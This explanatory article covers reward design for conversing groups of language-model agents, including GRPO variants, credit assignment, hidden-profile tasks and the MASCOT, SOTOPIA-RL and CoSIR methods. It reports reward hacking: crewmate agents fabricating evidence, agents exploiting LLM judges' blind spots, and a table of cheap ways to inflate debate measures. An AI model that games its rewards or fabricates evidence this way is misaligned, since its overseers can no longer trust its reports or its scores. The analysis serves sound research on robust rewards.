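# Group-Level Rewards for Conversations Between Language Models: Contribution, Diversity and the Risk of Rewarding the Wrong Outcome

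## Group conversations, team rewards and individual rewards

Language models increasingly work in groups. A developer gives several models, or several copies of one model, a common problem, and they exchange messages and return one joint answer. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and a numerical score called the *reward*, can adapt models to this work. A *group-level reward* is one score for what the group says or produces together. An *individual reward* depends only on one member's own answer or messages.

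The choice of reward matters because a conversation can go wrong in ways that a single model's answer cannot. Members may withhold information, agree too early, or leave the work to someone else. Designers of group-level rewards want useful contributions and more than one idea. They have to express these goals as a number and then rely on a training algorithm to credit the right behaviour, and either step can fail.

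### Training one model on a reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and a program draws one. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is any rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the action can be the whole response. Training repeatedly draws responses from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

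"High-scoring" needs a point of comparison, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the expected score with a second network of about the same size as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. With $G$ responses and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ receives the *advantage*

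$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j .$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 gives the right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, so the update makes the right answer more probable. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards (0.43 here), giving advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58, but several later variants omit this step. Because the mean is subtracted, only differences within the sample affect the update, which can distort rewards that depend on the group as a whole.

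### One training episode of a conversing group

Three agents must choose a site for a new clinic from Harbour, Station, Market and Hilltop. The clinic has to open this year and stay within reach of ambulances year-round. Some facts are common knowledge, and each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All three | On rent and number of patients nearby, Harbour is best, then Station, then Market, then Hilltop. |
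| All three | Two roads lead to Harbour: the bridge and the coast road. |
| Agent A | The bridge is about to close for two years of repairs. |
| Agent B | The coast road floods every winter. |
| Agent C | One landlord owns the Station and Market buildings and has just taken both off the market. |

Each agent alone would pick Harbour. Agent A thinks ambulances can use the coast road, Agent B thinks they can use the bridge, and Agent C has no reason to doubt Harbour. Together, their private facts rule out every site except Hilltop. All three are necessary. Without C's, for example, the group would drop Harbour and choose Station.

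A training episode, meaning one pass through such a task, runs as follows.

1. A program picks a task from a dataset and writes a prompt for each agent, with the common facts and that agent's private one.
2. The agents write messages over several turns. Each new prompt contains what the others have written so far.
3. After a fixed number of turns, or when the agents finish, the group commits to an answer, for instance by majority vote.
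4. A scoring program or another model computes the reward. Here it could be 1 for Hilltop and 0 for anything else.
5. The training algorithm turns the reward into advantages and updates the parameters behind each agent's messages.

MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO, is one well-documented algorithm of this type. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* on pairs of small models that wrote summaries, article introductions and code. In each turn, all agents write at the same time, and each turn can produce a reward. The algorithm credits a message with the sum of the rewards from its turn to the end, minus the average of that sum over all the sampled runs, including its own. This difference is the advantage, and it is the same for every agent. The joint score is used only in training, so each agent later needs only its own prompt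 and history.

MAGRPO gives each agent its own set of parameters. In many other systems, the agents are copies of one policy, which is updated using the messages from all of them. This is called *self-play*, a term from game-playing programs. In SPIRAL, for example, a shared policy plays both sides of zero-sum games, according to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trained groups with one policy and with several on planning, coding and mathematics, and found that which works better seems to depend on the task. Copies take few resources to run, but in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) note that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding voters soon stops improving a vote among them.

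### The conversing group and the sampling group

In GRPO, the "group" is the set of alternative responses that the algorithm samples for one prompt and compares. These responses don't form a conversation, because each is generated without access to the others. Papers on multi-agent training also use "group" for the agents who talk to each other, so separate terms are useful here. A *conversing group* is the set of agents that read and answer each other's messages, and a *sampling group* is the set of alternatives being compared.

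Training the clinic agents with GRPO involves both kinds of group. The program might run the conversation four times with three agents in each run, so the conversing group has three agents and the sampling group has four conversations. If only the first run ends with Hilltop, the rewards are again 1, 0, 0 and 0. Every message in the first run gets +0.75, whoever wrote it, and every message in the other runs gets −0.25.

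The comparison becomes less fair as the conversations go on. At the first turn, Agent B faces the same prompt in all four runs. By the second turn, Agent B may have read about the bridge in one run and about Harbour's low rent in another. Plain GRPO still compares the two replies as if they answered the same prompt, so an agent can gain or lose credit because of what others said earlier. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes this mismatch in its account of GRPO as a multi-agent baseline. The algorithm in *Stronger-MAS* addresses it by forming separate sampling groups for each agent and turn.

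### Who receives the reward

Under an individual reward, Agent A might earn 1 for voting Hilltop at the end, regardless of how B and C vote. Under a *team reward*, all three agents receive the same number, which depends on their joint answer.

An individual reward gives Agent A little reason to tell the others about the bridge, because A already knows about it and sharing doesn't improve A's own final vote, except perhaps by drawing out their facts in return. A team reward gives A more reason to share, because the message can change the joint answer. Liu and colleagues add a practical argument that individual rewards require someone to design a suitable score for every role, and these scores can conflict, while a joint reward leaves the agents free to specialise. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that team rewards work better. The methods that MAGRPO beat in the writing experiments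 were untrained models with different prompts, so the gain could come from training in general rather than from the team reward.

A team reward hides who did what. He and colleagues make this point about shared rewards generally, and the clinic example shows how such a reward can reinforce an empty message or discourage useful ones. Suppose A and B report their road closures, C writes only "I agree", and the group happens to guess Hilltop. The advantage of +0.75 makes C's empty message more probable. In another run, A and B send the same reports and C again adds nothing, but the group picks Station, so the two useful messages become less probable. Over very many runs the luck averages out, because reporting a closure raises the group's chances of choosing correctly. But training on long conversations takes a lot of compute, and a signal this noisy wastes much of it.

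*Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding how much of the group's reward each agent or message should receive. Two well-known methods are the *difference reward*, which compares the group's score with what it would have been without a given member, and *Shapley credit*, which averages a member's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Fine-grained methods are still rare for language models. Of the 84 works that Zhang (2026) assembled in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, 23 attach the reward signal to whole agents and two attach it to single messages. The collection is hand-picked, so these counts give only a rough idea of the field.

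Poor credit assignment allows *free-riding*, where an agent contributes little but receives the shared reward that others earn. A close counterpart in human groups is social loafing, where people put in less effort together than alone. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* gives the example of a tug of war, in which nobody can blame a particular member for losing. The analogy is imperfect because a language model does not get tired. Free-riding can still persist in training if the others usually succeed without an agent's help, because its messages then don't affect the reward and there is no pressure to improve them. If long messages are penalized, the agent gets more reward by free-riding.

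A reward can also be wrong for the whole group. Designers can seldom measure the outcome they want directly, so they train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for it. In the summarization task of Liu and colleagues, two agents wrote a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. The reward combined the ratio of the summaries' lengths, the overlap in their vocabulary, and a count of transition words to measure logical coherence. After training, the agents scored 94.5% of the maximum, compared with 36.7% for a single untrained model. However, none of the three components compares the summaries with the post, so the agents would lose no points for inaccuracy. Liu and colleagues describe the metrics as simple approximations. Raising a proxy reward without improving the intended outcome, or while harming it, is called *proxy gaming* or *reward hacking*. Rewarding the clinic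 agents for unanimous agreement would encourage this, since they could earn the maximum score by agreeing on Harbour immediately.

### Hidden profiles

The clinic task is a *hidden profile*, meaning that the facts needed for the right answer are split among the members, while the facts they all share point to a wrong one. The design goes back to Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, which begins with a three-person group that must choose between A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favour A and four favour B. All three members know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each privately holds two of the other six. Each member therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they pooled everything, A would win by seven to four.

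Stasser and Titus then ran the experiment with university students, who met in groups of four to choose among three fictitious candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight strengths and each rival had four. In one condition, each student read about only two of the best candidate's strengths but all four of one rival's. The four students could have pieced together the complete profiles by talking, but the groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support at the start.

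Two mechanisms explain this in Stasser and Titus's model. Members argue for what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each of three members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up about 66% of the time ($1 - 0.7^3$), while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a later meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision on a hidden profile than when all members had the same information.

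*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) applies the same test to language models with HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. A model generated most of them under three rules: the shared facts plus any one private fact must favour the wrong option, all the facts together must leave only the right one, and removing any private fact must make the answer uncertain again. The clinic task meets all three. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Across 15 models, the agents voted correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were correct 80.7% of the time.

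The weak point was getting the facts into the conversation. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in the first round, on 18 of the tasks, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Ordinary discussion can probably work better than the study suggests, because the prompts limited each message to one or two sentences and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer results are better where the procedure gets the facts across. A study by He and colleagues ran HiddenBench with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and two procedures that pass private facts between members. The groups scored 0.88 and 0.96, while the chance that at least one of several independent agents was right, on the same token budget, was 0.69 and 0.65.

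### Productivity and diversity

A designer wants a conversation to be productive, meaning it brings in facts, rules out options and ends with an answer. They also want it to be diverse, so that the group does more than repeat its first idea. The clinic agents can fail at either. If A praises Harbour's rent, B adds that many patients live nearby and C agrees, the group settles on the wrong site quickly and without dispute. If each agent defends a different site to the end, the group considers many options but reaches no decision.

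Stasser and Titus expected some initial disagreement to help, because it keeps a group from discussing only the case for one favourite. Li and colleagues tested a version of this by instructing some agents in groups of four to dissent. One dissenter raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 0.233 to 0.492, but with three dissenters it was only 0.242. In a separate trial where prompts made all the agents highly confrontational, about a quarter of individual votes were correct and no group reached a correct majority. Gemini-2.5-Flash groups were most accurate with no dissenters, at 0.889, and one dissenter cut their accuracy to 0.306.

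These figures come from prompting, not training, on a handful of tasks, so the exact values deserve little weight. The reversal between the two models deserves more. A fixed bonus for disagreement could therefore help one group find its missing facts but stop another from using the facts it already has.

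## Turning a whole conversation into one score

The clinic agents are easy to score because a program can compare their vote with Hilltop. Most conversations have no answer key. To train a group to draft a policy or comfort a lonely person, the designer has to decide where the score comes from. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a self-play method for group conversations, works with any single reward at the end of an episode and offers group satisfaction as an example, but the designer still has to find a way to measure satisfaction.

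### Checks, preference models and judges

The simplest way to score a conversation is to have a program check its final result. The program checks the group's answer against a reference, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, and returns 1, 0 or the fraction of tests passed. *Learning to Deliberate* (2025) bases part of its reward on two such checks, one of the group's decision with a particular agent's input and one of its decision without that input. These checks cover only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets full marks. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) makes a similar point about evaluation, that final accuracy shows how performance changed but not why one debate worked and another failed.

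Where no check exists, a designer can train a *reward model* on preferences. The input is a set of transcript pairs, each with a label for the better one, from a person or another language model. The reward model reads a transcript and outputs one number, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(Y_{\text{better}}) - r(Y_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

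If the reward model gives the better transcript 1.5 and the worse one 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so the scores rank conversations without showing whether any of them is good. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which only uses differences between scores. The more serious limit is that a reward model learns what the labellers noticed. It may also misjudge conversations unlike any in its training pairs, and a policy can start producing such conversations as it changes.

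The third source is an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the transcript alongside a written rubric and returns a grade. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), a judge gives a grade from 0 to 5 to the text that two negotiating agents agree on, and a negotiation that runs out of turns gets 0. A bad agreement therefore never scores less than no agreement. A judge has no information about the conversation beyond what its prompt contains. Unless the designer adds the clinic agents' private facts, the judge can't detect that Agent C kept quiet about the landlord, and it may give a fluent discussion of Harbour a high grade. Agents in training can learn to exploit such gaps in the judge's information.

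### MASCOT: training a director on whole conversations

*MASCOT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge and a preference model. Its system is a group of companion agents that offer emotional support or help with workplace meetings. In the emotional-support version, the Anchor validates the user's feelings, the Catalyst looks for causes and next steps, and the Beacon celebrates good news. Training starts with an individual reward that teaches these speakers to stay in character, after which they are frozen. The group reward then trains only the *director*, another model that reads the conversation, picks the next speaker and writes an instruction, such as to build on a small success the user mentioned. Because the speakers are frozen in this phase, they can't learn to free-ride or to contribute more.

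To train the director, a program picks a turn at random and uses frozen models to write the conversation up to that point. The director then writes several alternative instructions for that turn. After each one, the conversation runs to its end with a simulated user, who speaks with probability 0.5 at every turn. The sampling group therefore consists of full conversations with the same opening. This avoids comparing replies to different prompts, although chance in the later turns still affects the scores.

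The reward for an instruction $z_k$ and the full conversation $\mathbf{Y}$ that contains it, given the user's situation $x$, is

$$R_{\text{group}} = r_\psi(x, z_k, \mathbf{Y}) + \eta\, I_{\text{div}}(\mathbf{Y}) .$$

Here $r_\psi$ is a small reward model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its training data came from conversations that GPT-4o graded from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Wang and colleagues kept the pairs of conversations whose average grades differed by at least 0.5.

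| Group-level criterion | What earns a high grade |
|---|---|
| Engagement and contribution | Moving the discussion forward with new viewpoints, synthesis or help in reaching consensus |
| Originality and specificity | Insights grounded in this conversation that are neither generic nor repeats of another agent |
| Persona fidelity | Keeping to the assigned role, style and expertise |
| Relevance and coherence | Following logically from earlier turns and from the aim of the conversation |

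The diversity indicator $I_{\text{div}}$ is +1 if distinct personas contribute and −1 otherwise. Wang and colleagues set its weight $\eta$ to 1 without tuning, so a conversation with several speakers gets two points more than a monologue with the same model score. The indicator depends only on who spoke, so it is still +1 if the Anchor and the Beacon both tell the user how strong she is. Only the originality criterion, which makes up a quarter of the grade behind each label, can discourage this repetition.

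GPT-4o graded MASCOT and the alternatives on conversations from the Empathetic Dialogues dataset, with grades rescaled to 0–100. MASCOT averaged 57.9 on the group criteria for positive situations and 55.9 for negative ones, while the best alternatives reached 52.4 and 51.6. On originality, MASCOT led by about five points on this dataset but trailed MultiAgentESC, an earlier multi-agent support system, by 2.4 points on a second dataset not used in training.

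GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and served as the main judge, so MASCOT might have scored well only because it was trained on GPT-4o's preferences. Wang and colleagues tested this with two judges from other model families, which also ranked MASCOT first. Human raters who didn't know which system was which preferred MASCOT in 69% of 200 judgments against a group prompted with examples and step-by-step reasoning, and in 68.5% against MultiAgentESC. The improvement is therefore probably real. However, the raters' instructions listed criteria for individual replies, such as empathy and consistency, so their preferences are weak evidence about the group reward.

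The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, suggest that the group reward contributed little. Without persona training, the grade for empathetic support fell from 72.8 to 65.1. Without the group phase, the grade for social contribution fell only from 71.3 to 70.1, although Wang and colleagues also report more redundancy and call the phase essential. That variant used a random speaking order, so the 1.2-point drop reflects the loss of both the director's choices and its training. A poor director can lower grades much more. Shrinking it from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters reduced the average on the group criteria from 71.5 to 51.7. Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the diversity indicator, so that effect is unknown.

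One comparison in the study suggests that low overlap should not be a goal in itself. A group trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations repeated less wording between turns than MASCOT, with an overlap score of 0.18 against 0.32. But its agents contradicted each other the most, and the judge graded their replies on negative situations below those of an untrained group.

### SOTOPIA-RL: scoring each utterance

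*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) turns a conversation's score into a reward for each utterance. It uses SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social tasks for two agents, each with a private goal such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. After a dialogue ends, GPT-4o grades how far an agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and rates each of that agent's utterances from 0 to 1 for its contribution to the result. Each utterance's reward label is its rating multiplied by the dialogue's grade. An utterance rated 0.5 gets 4.5 in a dialogue graded 9, while no utterance can get more than 2 in a dialogue graded 2.

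Yu and colleagues made similar labels for two other dimensions, the effect on the relationship and the knowledge gained, then rescaled and averaged the three. They trained a reward model to predict this average from the conversation up to the utterance, and used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with those predictions as the reward. This reward is individual because it depends on one agent's own goal. The relationship dimension gives the agent some incentive to treat its partner well, but the reward doesn't require the partner to succeed.

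| Training method | Goal score on the hard tasks (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o dialogues only | 6.76 |
| Every utterance gets the full dialogue grade | 5.61 |
| Each utterance gets its own share, goal only | 7.21 |
| Each utterance gets its own share, three dimensions | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the same grade made the agent perform worse than imitation alone. This is a reason to be cautious about coarse scores, but they were especially weak in this set-up because the reward model had to predict the final grade from an unfinished conversation. MASCOT's reward model reads the complete conversation. Hindsight also mattered, since the final score was only 6.69 when GPT-4o rated utterances without seeing what came after them.

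Yu and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment in two ways. First, four annotators rated the utterances in 20 dialogues. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with each other's at 0.72 to 0.93, so GPT-4o agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed among themselves. Second, the annotators graded goal achievement in 28 conversations per training method. They gave the full method 5.89 and the goal-only version 5.80, while GPT-4o gave them 7.81 and 7.21. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation because people and GPT-4o rank the methods in the same order. But the benefit of the two extra dimensions is 0.60 points in GPT-4o's grades and only 0.09 in the human grades, which is too small to establish anything with 28 conversations per method.

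Training on the extra dimensions may also have made the model worse at keeping secrets. SOTOPIA scores this on a scale from −10 to 0, which was not part of the reward. Across all tasks, the average fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 after training on three dimensions, but was −0.06 after training on the goal alone. A plausible explanation is that telling a partner something personal builds the relationship and invites information in return.

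To show that the agents had not collapsed into short, formulaic replies, Yu and colleagues counted words and turns. The average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation to 77 after full training, and the average dialogue from 14 turns to 20. These counts rule out terse replies but can't establish diversity, because an agent can repeat the same offer over 20 long turns and a group can cover four ideas in four short ones. Testing for diverse ideas requires comparing what the utterances mean. The growth in length could even be a warning sign, since an LLM judge may give longer answers better grades.

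### Measuring how a debate unfolds

Another approach is to measure the discussion itself. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives four such measures from theories of democratic deliberation. Agents play city-planning stakeholders or politicians in debates of up to five rounds. In each round, an agent states its position on a proposal from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and explains it. An LLM judge rates the explanation from 0 to 1.

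*Engagement* is the average change in an agent's position from one round to the next, multiplied by the rating of its explanation. A move from −2 to +1 with an explanation rated 0.8 counts as 2.4. *Responsiveness* is how often agents move closer to the others' average position, again weighted by the ratings.

*Influence asymmetry* shows whether one agent dominates. An agent gains influence whenever another moves towards its previous position. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all influence among $A$ agents, then

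$$\text{Asymmetry} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A},$$

which is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when a single agent has all the influence.

*Balance* has nothing to do with speaking time here. It is high when disagreement fades gradually. Let $C_{\text{total}}$ be the fall in the spread of positions over the whole debate, $C_{\max}$ the largest fall in one round, and $V$ the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing. For a debate of $T$ rounds,

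$$\text{Balance} = \left(1 - \frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\text{total}}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{V}{T-2}\right),$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the spread shrinks from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, balance is 0.67. If it drops from 1.6 to 0.4 in one round and stays there, balance is 0.

As a basic test, Pitre and colleagues prompted agents to misbehave in specific ways. Each measure changed most in response to the fault it was meant to detect. For example, the engagement score fell by 81% when agents refused to change position. The researchers then showed three annotators 60 pairs of debates on each of two subjects and asked which debate in each pair had the better deliberation. The table gives the share of pairs in which each signal agreed with the majority of annotators, across three models and a mixed group. Agreement by chance would be 0.50.

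| Signal | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the group reached consensus | 0.53–0.57 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Grade from an LLM judge | 0.58–0.63 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Engagement | 0.61–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Responsiveness | 0.69–0.73 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Balance | 0.66–0.73 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Low influence asymmetry | 0.70–0.76 | 0.65–0.70 |

Consensus, an obvious candidate for a reward, did barely better than chance. The advantage of the process measures over the judge is harder to interpret. Annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, so some of their agreement with the process measures comes from the instructions. The sample is also small, and with 60 pairs a value of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06. Three of the measures rely on an LLM's ratings of the explanations, but balance uses only the positions and did about as well.

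Checking the scores against correct answers is a more independent test. On 100 multiple-choice questions, the average of the process measures had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with correctness, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the judge and 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When most agents started with a wrong answer, debates that scored high on the process measures reached the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for low-scoring debates.

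### Process measures as rewards

Pitre and colleagues used their measures to evaluate debates, not to train agents. All four could in principle serve as proxy rewards, since a program can compute them without an answer key, but their formulas suggest easy ways to inflate each one. The right-hand column below is inferred from those formulas.

| Measure | Intended behaviour | Cheap way to raise it |
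|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Changing position for good reasons | Start with an exaggerated position and retreat from it with a polished explanation |
| Responsiveness | Taking others' arguments into account | Drift towards the majority |
| Low influence asymmetry | No member dominates | Take turns giving way |
| Balance | Disagreement fades gradually | Stage a disagreement and concede a little each round |

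Responsiveness looks the most dangerous for a hidden profile. On multiple-choice questions, an agent earns it by switching to an answer that more of the others support. The first clinic agent to switch from Harbour to Hilltop would earn nothing, while an agent that left Hilltop to rejoin the Harbour majority would be rewarded. Language models already tend to conform. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that excessive agreeableness between debating agents makes disagreement collapse before the group reaches the right answer, and leaves accuracy below that of a single agent. Balance has a related flaw, because it gives 0 to a divided group that agrees as soon as a member produces decisive evidence.

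In Pitre and colleagues' data, accuracy rose as the measures went from low to moderate values, but for several measures it then levelled off or fell. A penalty for very low values therefore seems safer than a reward that keeps growing with the measure, although none of these studies tested such a penalty.

Tying the process to the result is another safeguard. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a compact judge model that can hold a panel discussion before it rules. One part of its reward depends on whether holding or skipping the discussion helped the final outcome, with a penalty for discussions that spoil a correct first judgment. *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) rewards improvement at each step:

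$$b_t = 0.3\,\Delta q_t + 0.2\,\Delta g_t - 0.01,$$

where $\Delta q_t$ and $\Delta g_t$ are the changes in assessed quality and in agreement. Because a later fall cancels an earlier rise, agents gain nothing by swinging back and forth. They can still profit from a bad consensus. If quality drops by 0.2 while agreement rises by 0.5, this term is +0.03. A separate reward for the agent in the challenger role pushes the other way, since it goes up when disagreement improves quality and down when disagreement lowers it.

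Rewards for participation can also fail when most training examples call for silence. *When2Speak* (2026) used GRPO to teach a model when to speak in a group conversation. About 28 of the 32 examples in a random batch called for silence, so the model immediately learned never to speak. Preventing this required constraining the mix of examples in each batch.

The clinic group most needs messages that give the others facts they lack, but none of these process measures captures whether a message does that. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) addresses this with separate rewards for sharing information and for requesting it.

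## Rewarding messages for what they tell the group

A message can be rewarded for how far it moves its listeners towards the right answer. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a game based on *Among Us*, where four crewmates try to identify an impostor by talking and then voting. After each message, a program checks how every surviving crewmate would vote and adds up the probabilities they assign to the real impostor. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum. The full method also trains crewmates directly to predict the impostor, and they won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. Adding the message reward to the prediction training made a relatively small difference.

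The reward had a serious flaw, because listeners' belief in the right answer can rise whether or not the evidence is real. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence to convince the others to vote out the right player.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* keeps the basic idea but makes the evidence checkable. Its method, CoSIR (Collaboration via Surprisal-based Information Rewards), trains agents on a task so simple that a program can list every fact, verify every claim and compute what each agent should believe.

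### The rating table and team surprisal

In each CoSIR task, a table rates four options on five attributes as poor (−1), average (0) or good (+1), and the best option has the highest total. The program discards tables with a tie for first place. Two to four agents each receive a briefing with some of the ratings, then talk for three to eight rounds. In 45% of the tasks, the briefings form a hidden profile, in which the shared ratings favour a wrong option. The other tasks split the table in different ways, and some agents may lean towards the right option from the start.

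A program called the *Bayesian evaluator* works out what an agent should believe. It goes through every complete table that fits the ratings the agent has seen, and an option's probability is the share of those tables in which it wins. The tables are easy to count by hand in a smaller version of the clinic problem, with two sites and two attributes.

| | Rent | Access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilltop | −1 | +1 | 0 |
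| Harbour | 0 | −1 | −1 |

An agent who knows none of the ratings gives each site a probability of 1/2. Suppose the agent learns that Hilltop's access is +1. The three unknown ratings have 27 possible combinations. Hilltop wins in 17 of them, Harbour wins in 4, and the other 6 are ties, which don't count. The agent now gives Hilltop a probability of 17/21, or about 0.81.

An agent's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability it should give the correct option. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Surprisal is 2 bits at a probability of 1/4, 1 bit at 1/2 and 0 at certainty. *Team surprisal* is the sum over the $n$ agents,

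$$\Phi = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i),$$

where $y^*$ is the correct option and $K_i$ is agent $i$'s briefing plus the reports it has received. The value of a message is the amount by which it lowers team surprisal.

Suppose Agent 1 reports a rating that Agents 2 and 3 don't know, and the probability each of them assigns to the correct option rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the report is worth 2 bits in total. If Agent 1 repeats the report, no probability changes, so the repetition is worth nothing. If Agent 2 had already known the rating, the first report would have been worth only 1 bit.

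The logarithm gives every doubling of probability the same reward. Going from 1/4 to 1/2 earns one bit, while going from 3/4 to 1 earns 0.42 bits. In the *Among Us* experiment, both changes would earn 0.25. CoSIR also differs in using the evaluator's probabilities instead of the listeners' own votes, so a speaker's reward doesn't depend on persuasive wording or on whether listeners understand a useful report.

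The actual rewards are lower than these values because each listener has a 30% chance of missing an ordinary message during training. The program therefore multiplies the value by 0.7, which turns two bits into 1.4. If a message contains several ratings, the program divides the message's value among them, sometimes by Shapley credit.

### Requests and private answers

Because a question doesn't tell the others anything about the options, CoSIR scores a request by the value of a truthful reply. The program looks up the requested rating in the complete table and calculates how much team surprisal would fall if everyone received it. It caps this value at two bits and multiplies it by the chance that the agent with the answer will speak again, so a two-bit request with an even chance of a further turn earns 1. The program credits the request immediately, whether or not anyone replies. An agent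 loses 0.10 each time it speaks without answering a request it could answer.

Requests are worth scoring separately from results because an agent's poor use of the answers can hide the value of asking. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), agents trained on final outcomes earned higher rewards without gathering more information. When the researchers kept the agents' questions fixed but used a stronger method to handle the answers, informative questions became much more closely linked to reward. *ECHO* (2026) also supports crediting questions directly. With a reward for each turn, its agents resolved 66.1% of episodes late in training, compared with 17.1% when GRPO used only the return of the whole episode.

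CoSIR addresses the use of information through private answers. An agent gives one before each of its turns and another after the last round. It picks an option and adds up the ratings it knows for all $k$ options. The reward is

$$r_i = P(\hat{y}_i \mid K_i) + \frac{\text{number of correct totals}}{k},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the option it picked. A total is correct if it matches the agent's available ratings, with unknown ratings counted as zero.

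The first term depends on the evidence, not on which option is best. An agent who knows only that Hilltop's rent is −1 earns 0.81 for picking Harbour and 0.19 for picking Hilltop, although Hilltop is the right answer. Rewarding the right answer instead would reinforce lucky guesses. In the hidden-profile tasks, the option favoured by the shared ratings is always wrong, so under that reward agents might also learn to reject it without exchanging any facts.

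*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested an evidence-based reward on single agents that search for clues in visual puzzles. An agent that answers while two possibilities remain open gets the same low reward whether or not it guesses correctly. Training with this reward raised the share of episodes in which agents answered with sufficient evidence from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12% and from 36% to 74% on three benchmarks. Agents trained on the final answer alone were, on average, less accurate than the untrained models.

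### Rules against inflated scores

The fall in team surprisal is still a proxy, so an agent could make it larger without helping anyone. CoSIR has a rule against each of the following tricks.

| Way to inflate the score | Rule |
|---|---|
| Invent a rating that favours the right option | A rating earns credit only if it is correct and the speaker has it from the briefing or a received report. A fabricated one costs 0.05 plus any harm to listeners' probabilities. |
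| Guess a hidden rating correctly | The same rule gives no credit for a correct rating without support. |
| Repeat what everyone knows | Each stated rating costs 0.01. |
| State a false rating, then earn credit for correcting it | The program removes the false rating from the record before it values the correction. |
| Ask for a rating the agent already has | The request earns nothing and costs 0.10. |
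| Repeat a question that is still open | The repeated request earns nothing. |

An agent that passes on someone else's false rating in good faith loses only the 0.01. Otherwise, agents would have a reason not to relay anything they couldn't verify.

*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) shows why messages need a penalty. In its experiment, several speakers each saw one image of a scene and described it to a listener that saw none. Their reward was the probability that the listener, a frozen model, assigned to the right answer. The reward did not penalize length, and the most accurate variant wrote 108 words on a budget of 60. CoSIR's penalty would only partly prevent this, because it applies to stated ratings and not to other text.

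A true fact can also make the right option look worse at first. The table shows what happens to one listener in the two-site example when the facts arrive in an unlucky order.

| Report | Probability of Hilltop afterwards | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hilltop's rent is −1 | 0.19 | −1.39 |
| Hilltop's access is +1 | 0.50 | +1.39 |
| Harbour's access is −1 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

CoSIR replaces the negative value with zero if the speaker has support for the fact, so the first report costs only 0.01.

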